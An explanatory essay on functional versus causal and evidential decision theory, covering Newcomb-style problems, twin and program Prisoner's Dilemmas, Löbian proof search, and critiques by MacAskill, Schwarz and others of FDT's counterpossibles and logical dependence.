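The predictor in Newcomb's problem formed her prediction by studying me, so my decision rule physically influenced what she did. A causal theorist who chooses a rule instead of an act will therefore leave box A. But my rule has no causal influence on my twin's, so updateless CDT still recommends defecting against the twin. A program game is like Newcomb's problem in that my program physically influences your response.

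The theories still make different recommendations when neither program reads the other. Suppose that we are twins and our programs run in separate rooms without any input, so that choosing a program is just choosing an act. CDT recommends DefectBot, while FDT recommends CooperateBot because you will submit whatever I submit. Even if the programs do read each other, two CDT twins can both submit DefectBot, since that is also an equilibrium. FDT twins compare both submitting DefectBot with both submitting FairBot, and they submit FairBot.

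The other point of disagreement is whether the player can revise the choice at the moment of acting. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert. The driver, who can detect lies with 99% accuracy, will take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. To the hitchhiker, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

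Once she is in the city, paying has no further benefit, so CDT recommends keeping the money. EDT does too, because she already knows that the driver rescued her. FDT recommends paying, since the driver's decision depended on what her decision function would output in the city. If the driver's accuracy is the same for honest and dishonest hitchhikers, those who would pay lose

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

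on average, and those who would not pay lose $990,000.

The same thing can happen with programs. Suppose you read my FairBot and commit yourself to cooperating, and I then get a chance to override my program. If I follow CDT, I override it and get 3 instead of 2. If you had foreseen this, you would have defected and we would have got 1 each. A CDT player who foresees this problem would therefore give up almost 1 unit of payoff for a lock that prevents later changes.

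An FDT player needs no lock if you predicted what they would do with the chance to override the program. But if you studied only the file, and your decision didn't depend on how the player handles such chances, FDT also recommends overriding the program and defecting, since FDT players don't keep promises for their own sake.

### The case for FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from results: FDT players earn more than CDT players in Newcomb's problem, and more than both CDT and EDT players in Parfit's desert. They also point out that a CDT player would sign a binding agreement to leave box A if it took effect before the predictor made her prediction. If it is rational to bind oneself to an action, they argue, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had. Under CDT, however, players should stop using CDT for future problems of this kind but keep using it for any already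 under way. Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and hold that rational plans can be inconsistent over time.

Since philosophers' intuitions about Newcomb's problem are divided, Levinstein and Soares look for cases with less controversial answers. Against EDT they use *XOR Blackmail*. There is a rumour that my house has termites, which would cost me $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. She sends me a letter if and only if exactly one of these holds:

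1. The rumour is false, and I will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter.
2. The rumour is true, and I will not pay.

Once I receive the letter, paying would show that I have no termites, so EDT recommends paying. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. CDT and FDT both assign the same probability to termites whether or not I pay, so they rate paying as worse by exactly $1,000. This resembles the case of the classmate, except that the tickle defence doesn't help EDT, because however well I know my inclinations, I don't know whether I have termites until I know whether I will pay.

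Against CDT they use *Death on Olympus*. Death, who is a perfect predictor, tells me that he is coming for me tomorrow. He has already chosen where to wait. I can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to me. Dying on Olympus would let me talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501. My net payoffs in dollars are:

| I go to | Death waits in Aleppo | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits on Olympus |
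|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Either city beats Olympus in every column, so climbing is dominated, and any standard version of CDT rules it out. A CDT player therefore goes to one of the cities, dies there and gets 0. But Death will be wherever I go, so only the outcomes on the diagonal are possible, and the best of these is the 500 for climbing Olympus. FDT and EDT players both climb, so this case counts only against CDT.

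This argument has the same structure as the one for cooperating with a twin, with Death in the twin's place. Someone unpersuaded by the twin argument could also be unpersuaded by this one. The Olympus case has the advantage that nobody can describe the dominated option as generous or naive. The player who takes it ends up with $500 that the CDT player was sure not to get.

### The reply that these problems reward irrationality

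Causal theorists have long had an answer to why they aren't rich if they are so rational. As Yudkowsky and Soares report it, the answer is that Newcomb's predictor rewards people disposed to act irrationally. One can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory. For example, a predictor could give a fortune to everyone who picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, but this would not show that alphabetical order is a good guide to action.

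In the twin dilemma, a causal theorist can argue that the FDT players did better than the CDT players because they were luckier in their opponents, and that they still chose badly. On this view, each CDT player faced someone who was going to defect, so the most either could get was 1, which both got. Each FDT player faced someone who was going to cooperate, and got 2 when they could have got 3 by defecting.

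Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the action she predicts, not to how the player decides on it, so anyone can get the million by predictably leaving box A. They call a problem *fair* if the outcome depends only on what the player does in it. A problem that paid people for being EDT players, whatever they did, would be unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

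Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose a predictor keeps a copy of an FDT player and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. This seems unfair, because FDT players always lose and others may not. But the punishment depends only on the action, so the informal definition of fairness doesn't exclude it.

They also deny that dominance is a neutral standard. To say that defecting dominates cooperating, I have to hold something fixed while I vary my choice. A CDT player holds your action fixed, but if I hold fixed the dependence between our choices, as an FDT player does, cooperating with a twin dominates defecting. So a causal theorist who appeals to dominance is restating CDT.

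This is right, but average earnings aren't a neutral standard either. Comparing rich one-boxers with poor two-boxers gives each player credit for what the predictor did in response to their disposition, and the dispute is about whether players should get that credit. The earnings do settle how I would design a player for games with twins and good predictors. If I cared only about its winnings, I would not design it to choose its acts by CDT. A causal theorist can agree, because designing the player would cause the better results.

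### An evolutionary model

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, modelled a population of 10,000 that began with equal numbers of Defectors, Cooperators and FDT agents. The Defectors stood for CDT agents, and the Cooperators cooperated with everyone. Randomly paired agents played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and those with higher scores were more likely to reproduce. A small rate of mutation kept every type in the population.

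Before choosing, each agent received a signal about the other's type, which was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents calculated that they should cooperate when the signal indicated another FDT agent and defect otherwise. They defected against agents they took for Cooperators, just as they would against CooperateBot. Topper's payoffs are ours multiplied by 3, plus 1, so the 75% threshold still applies. On our scale, first-generation payoffs averaged 1.93 for FDT agents, 1.7 for Defectors and 0.7 for Cooperators.

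FDT agents came to dominate the population even when Defectors made up about nine tenths of it at the start, though they then needed mutation to get established. The signal's accuracy mattered more than the starting share of Defectors. At 60% accuracy or below, cooperating was never worthwhile for FDT agents, and they did no better than Defectors. At about 65%, they eventually took over.

These results depend on which types Topper included. There was no impostor type, which would send the FDT signal and always defect. In the first generation, an FDT agent averages 1.9 against another FDT agent, while an impostor would average 2.8 against the same opponent, at least until FDT agents learned to distrust the signal. Topper also stipulated that two FDT agents who receive the same signal make the same choice. The FDT agents in effect followed a fixed instruction to cooperate with anyone who appeared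 to be their own type, and agents who followed that instruction without any decision theory would have spread just as well.

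## Testing a claim that two choices are logically dependent

Topper stipulated that two FDT agents with the same signal make the same choice. Outside a simulation, someone has to show that two players are linked this way, and the claim "if I cooperate, so will you" can be wrong for several reasons.

### Supposing something impossible

A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If my decision function returns "cooperate" in this game, it could not have returned "defect", just as 6288 + 1048 could not have been 7337. Yet an FDT player has to work out what would follow if the function had returned "defect". Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a *counterpossible*.

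Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of counterpossibles, which they call FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT player also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's prediction would change.

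The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, is less hopeful. He points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that when mathematicians suppose there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. Every statement follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, then supposing that my function returns "defect" implies both that you defect and that you cooperate.

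We would also have to decide what stays the same. Suppose my function actually defects against both my twin and DefectBot. If I imagine it cooperating with my twin instead, does it still defect against DefectBot? If it doesn't, and I expect to meet DefectBot too, I might refuse to cooperate with my twin because doing so would lower my payoff against DefectBot.

Schwarz wonders why FDT needs an impossible supposition, since I could instead suppose that I am the kind of agent who cooperates here. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* develops this idea by distinguishing two readings of "my decision function." It can name the particular function I use, whose outputs could not have been different. It can also mean whatever function I use, which could have been another one, just as the number of players in this game could have been three instead of two.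 Kocurek argues that the second reading suits most people, who don't know which function they use, and that it gives FDT's usual answer in Newcomb's problem. The first reading matters for a player who is certain which function they use and stays certain even while supposing a different output. A program that can read its own source code may be such a player.

This solution suits predictors better than twins. If I had used a different function, a predictor who studied me would have made a different prediction, but your function would not have changed as a result. To conclude that you would cooperate too, I must also assume that we would still use the same function, which is the link I wanted to test. Yudkowsky and Soares found a similar problem with a variant of FDT in which players ask which function it would be best to use. Such a player still has to imagine that everyone who predicts their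 actual function treats it as if it behaved like the alternative being considered.

Schwarz's other worry is that a player who supposes a mathematical falsehood, while remaining certain of the axioms that refute it, no longer has coherent probabilities. Kocurek replies that the theorist and the player can use words such as "not" differently. The probabilities still add up because the theorist's "not" follows ordinary logic, even if the player's "not" doesn't during an impossible supposition. Kocurek accepts that the reply leaves open which consequences the player should draw, and that this depends on context.

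Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, gave a related reply in comments on an earlier draft of MacAskill's critique (discussed below). Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, doesn't require certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. But the only conditional it has produced so far is closer to EDT's than to the one FDT needs. Demski said that defining the right conditional is a grave difficulty. He also argued that CDT must face it too because physics is mathematics, but later withdrew that argument.

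Work on the problem continues in logic, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026), and in the theory of learning agents. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a player who considers an action it was certain not to take infers that it lives in a different universe from the actual one. The other player may act differently in that universe, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. But the theory has to include the possible relations between the players from the start, and it can't be used to determine whether two particular players are related in that way.

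### How a true conditional can cost $9

A program could try to avoid strange suppositions by proving ordinary statements of the form "if I do this, I get that". Suppose the program can take either $1 or $10. It should prove that if it takes the $1, it gets $1, and that if it takes the $10, it gets $10. It would then take the $10.

But my search might instead find the statement "If I take the $10, I get nothing." I would then take the $1, which makes the statement true, because a material "if … then" is true whenever its "if" part is false. Logicians call such a conditional *vacuous*.

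By Löb's theorem, I could prove this statement without already knowing that I would take the $1. Call it S, and suppose my program looks for a proof of S, takes the $1 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10.

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. My program finds it and takes the $1.
3. I therefore don't take the $10, so S is true.
4. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves □S → S.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. My program finds the proof and takes the $1.

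The program has acted on a valid proof of a true statement. Experience won't correct it, because it predicted $1 from taking the $1 and got $1. A sound proof search can find misleading conditionals only about options that the program doesn't take.

The same thing can happen in our game. "If I cooperate, you defect" is true whenever I defect. A program that looks for a proof of this statement first will compare a payoff of 0 with a payoff of 1 and defect, even against its own copy, although it could also prove that they both act alike. DIMCID defected against everyone for much the same reason.

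There are several possible remedies:

- *Forbid the program to prove anything about its own action.* The program can't enforce this, because it can't recognise every coded description of itself.
- *Trust the search to find the useful conditional first.* The useful one seems simpler, but contributors to LessWrong have constructed a valid search that finds the vacuous one first. They have also constructed a game whose code misleads a well-behaved search.
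- *Prove only what the other player does, and look up the payoffs afterwards.* This seems to prevent opponents from exploiting the program in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the program must take the payoff table on trust, and it may still prove "if I cooperate, you defect" about its own copy.
- *Take any option that the program proves it won't take.* The rules of the game imply that if I take the $10, I get $10. If PA also proved S, it would follow that I don't take the $10. I would then take it, so PA would have proved a falsehood. If PA is sound, S therefore has no proof.

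The last remedy works for the $10, but it makes the program harder to cooperate with. If PA proved that the program cooperates, it would also prove that the program doesn't defect, and the program would then defect. So if PA is sound, it never proves that the program cooperates, and a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA defects against the program.

A commenter on *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* suggests another approach. The program looks for an action such that, if the program provably takes it, the program wins. It then takes that action, so it never relies on a conditional about something it won't do. But "winning" has to be a fixed target, such as getting at least $10, and the commenter concedes that finding the highest possible payoff this way is harder.

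### When two machines compute the same function

Even if we can suppose a different output, we still need to know which other systems change with it. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there may be no fact about which ones do. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't, so it shows −7336 when ours shows 7336. If the minus sign marks negative numbers there, the foreign calculator adds and then reverses the sign. If it marks positive numbers, both calculators just add. Nothing inside the machines determines which description is correct, so FDT's advice seems to depend on how we interpret the display.

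One reply in the comments is that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning we can translate either display into the other, and that the problem specifies which translation matters. If I say "one-box" and a simulation of me says "une boîte", the predictor still fills the box.

In our game, the payoff table defines what counts as cooperating. Suppose your program computes exactly what mine does, but a device then reverses its answer. Whether or not we count our programs as still computing the same function, you do the opposite of what I do, so I should defect.

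This reply works less well against MacAskill's further point. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs a program if some mapping links its states to the program's steps. There are so many mappings that part of the US economy might happen to run my decision function. If it did, I would have to imagine a different economy whenever I supposed that my function had a different output.

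Demski agrees that a successful account must avoid this consequence, and that FDT's supporters don't yet have such an account. He thinks others need one too, since anyone who believes that suffering depends on what a brain computes needs facts about what brains compute.

One could require a mapping that we can state before we know the answers. "Reverse the sign" passes, because it covers every sum. A mapping from the economy to my decisions would probably have to list each decision, so the mapping itself would supply the answers. This is only a partial solution, because a mapping's simplicity is a matter of degree. Program games mostly avoid the problem, since their rules specify the programming language and how to run the programs.

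The dispute continued in June 2026, when *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* repeated the calculator example. A few days later, *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* proposed a version of FDT designed to avoid MacAskill's and Schwarz's objections. The paper accepts that FDT may be underdefined, but argues that well-defined variants can achieve FDT's aims.

### When I already know the result

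I may have no good reason to act on the fact that two systems compute the same function. In MacAskill's best-known example, *Bomb*, a long-dead predictor simulated me to predict whether I would take the left or the right of two open boxes. If she predicted "right", she put a bomb in the left box. Otherwise she left it empty. Taking the right box costs $100. She made one mistake in every 10^24 predictions. I can see a bomb in the left box, and she left a note saying that she predicted "right".

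MacAskill says FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death, because if my function returned "left", the simulation would have returned "left" too and there would be no bomb. He objects that I should take the better option when I know exactly what each one will lead to.

Demski answers that we should judge the choice by the odds before the player sees the bomb. Players who would take the right box almost always lose $100. Players who would take the left box lose nothing, except in one case in 10^24, when they burn to death. By that standard, taking the left box is better unless burning to death is worse than losing $10^26. Demski compares the objection to a gambler's complaint after losing an excellent bet. Other commenters add that MacAskill's principle would also stop Parfit's hitchhiker from paying the driver.

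Another commenter points out that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, its input was different from mine, so I can take the right box without changing what the simulation did. The commenter thinks theories like FDT would recommend this. If the simulation saw a bomb, I can't tell whether I am the simulation or the person. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* rejects this kind of uncertainty because we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and I know that I am.

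In Schwarz's example *Procreation*, which involves no simulation, I know that having children would make me miserable. My father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, I might well not exist, and I would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells me to have children, and in this situation FDT players have worse lives than CDT players. My father and I may really have computed the same function, but I already exist, and it is hard to see why our computing the same function should lead me to make myself miserable.

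Schwarz also explains how players could cooperate without any logical dependence. Suppose two CDT players each care about the other's payoff as much as their own. The sum of their payoffs is 2 + *a* + *b*, so cooperating raises it by 1 whatever the other does. Both players therefore cooperate, but their matching choices don't show that they share a function. Unlike conditional cooperators, they would also cooperate with DefectBot.

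### Twins who are only similar

Most predictions don't involve running anyone's decision function. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take only one box in Newcomb's problem and that the English tend to take both. FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes here, which he thinks undermines its original motivation. Several commenters think this recommendation is correct, as it was for the predictor who looked only at eye colour. Demski adds that my choice could still be weakly linked to the prediction. If a tenth of Scots decide as I do because we all read the same fairy tale, then supposing that I choose differently means supposing that they do too, though this may not be enough to change the prediction.

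Similar reasoners raise the same problem. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* starts from the fact that real players can't apply an ideal decision theory exactly. They have limited computing power, so they use estimates and shortcuts, and no two of them are likely to use the same ones. If we both approximate the same theory, the graph is

my choice ← my approximation ← ideal theory → your approximation → your choice.

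If I suppose that my approximation had a different output, your choice stays the same. Our choices are only correlated, like those of two pupils with the same teacher, so FDT recommends defecting. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an FDT player cooperates with someone who runs "a close approximation" of the same algorithm, but according to the post, the paper doesn't explain why a close approximation is enough.

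The post favors using conditional probabilities, asking how likely you are to cooperate *given* that my procedure returns "cooperate". Suppose I consider the ideal theory equally likely to recommend either action, and each of us independently follows it with probability *r*. We match with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)². With our payoffs, I should cooperate if this is more than 75%, which requires *r* to be above about 0.854.

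The correlation disappears if I find out what the ideal theory recommends, because I then learn nothing more about your choice from mine. It may also be weak to begin with if two developers give their programs different starting principles and the programs improve themselves separately. The programs may then not end up similar enough, and according to the post, its own proposal might not produce cooperation.

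FDT's defenders could reply that we might use the same approximation. In our game, this reply works only if the probability of that is more than ½, and there are countless ways to approximate a theory. They could also let each player imagine being the ideal reasoner. But if I expect you to imagine this and cooperate, I gain by defecting, and the same is true for you.

A better objection is that we may both apply the theory exactly to a problem this simple, even if we approximate it elsewhere. The post replies that we would then have to agree precisely on which problems to treat exactly, because it represents a theory as a complete table of situations and actions. That requirement seems too strict, because two calculators that round long decimals differently still give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, and for the same reason that two identical calculators do. A commenter similarly objects that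 the post takes the rules of these graphs too seriously, since people draw them to get a practical model of what happens when they decide.

MacAskill also objects more generally to the line between prediction and correlation. A series of tiny changes could turn a physical process that merely correlates with my choice into a predictor of it. At some point FDT's recommendation would suddenly switch, and he finds it implausible that a tiny change could matter so much. Demski and others reply that any theory that picks the best option has such switches. If one hotel gradually raises its price, at some point I book the other. This answers the complaint about suddenness, but we still need to know what makes a process count as running my function.

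### Hearing that we will match, or that you will cooperate

*Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* asks whether these links are facts about what a player knows. Suppose you and I each choose red or blue. We get 10 each if we both choose red, and nothing otherwise. You are going to choose red, and someone tells me either that we will choose alike or that you will choose red. I choose red in either case, so both statements are true.

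However, I let your choice vary with mine if I hear that we will choose alike, but hold it fixed if I hear that you will choose red. The post concludes that these suppositions are about my state of knowledge, since nothing else differs between the two cases.

The two kinds of information lead to the same act in this game, but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| What I hear | Cooperation game | Prisoner's Dilemma |
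|---|---|---|
| We will choose alike | 10 for red, 0 for blue: choose red | 2 for cooperating, 1 for defecting: cooperate |
| You will choose red, or cooperate | 10 for red, 0 for blue: choose red | 2 for cooperating, 3 for defecting: defect |

Learning that you will cooperate can even break the logical link between our choices. If you are a copy of my program but have been told nothing, our inputs now differ, and our shared function could return "defect" for me and "cooperate" for you.

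If I hear both statements in the cooperation game, only red is compatible with them, so I have nothing left to suppose. The post also claims that whatever happens was the only thing that could have happened. One commenter objects that this assumes determinism, which armchair reasoning about decisions can't establish. Another replies that determinism doesn't matter here, because a program in a deterministic toy world would still need a way to consider its options.

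I think the post is right about suppositions, but the link between the choices doesn't depend on knowledge. Two calculators give the same answer whether or not anyone knows they both add. What I know determines whether I can use their agreement. Soares (2022), in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, similarly separates the person from the decision procedure. He thinks his decision procedure controls what follows from each of its instances, but he doesn't think he personally controls what a past predictor did.

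### A checklist

Before relying on "if I cooperate, so will you", I can ask these questions:

| Question | Two people who reason alike | Two copies of one program |
|---|---|---|
| What do I suppose when I suppose that I cooperate? | That I am someone who cooperates here, which is possible | That our code returns "cooperate" on this input, which may be impossible |
| Could the claim be true only because I will defect? | Yes, unless I have evidence of how you choose when people like you cooperate | No, because it follows from our having the same code and input |
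| Do we run the same procedure on the same input? | Probably not, since our memories and shortcuts differ | Yes, unless we receive different names, roles, news or random numbers |
| Is the link strong enough in our game? | Only if we match more than 75% of the time, after I allow for what I know about my own inclinations | Yes, if both machines are reliable |
| Would forcing my action change yours? | No | No |

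For the two people, the answers usually amount to a correlation, and an FDT player can count only the part of it that comes from shared reasoning. With the two copies, an FDT player has a good reason to cooperate, if we can make sense of the supposition in the first row. A CDT player who accepts every other answer will still defect in both cases because of the last row.
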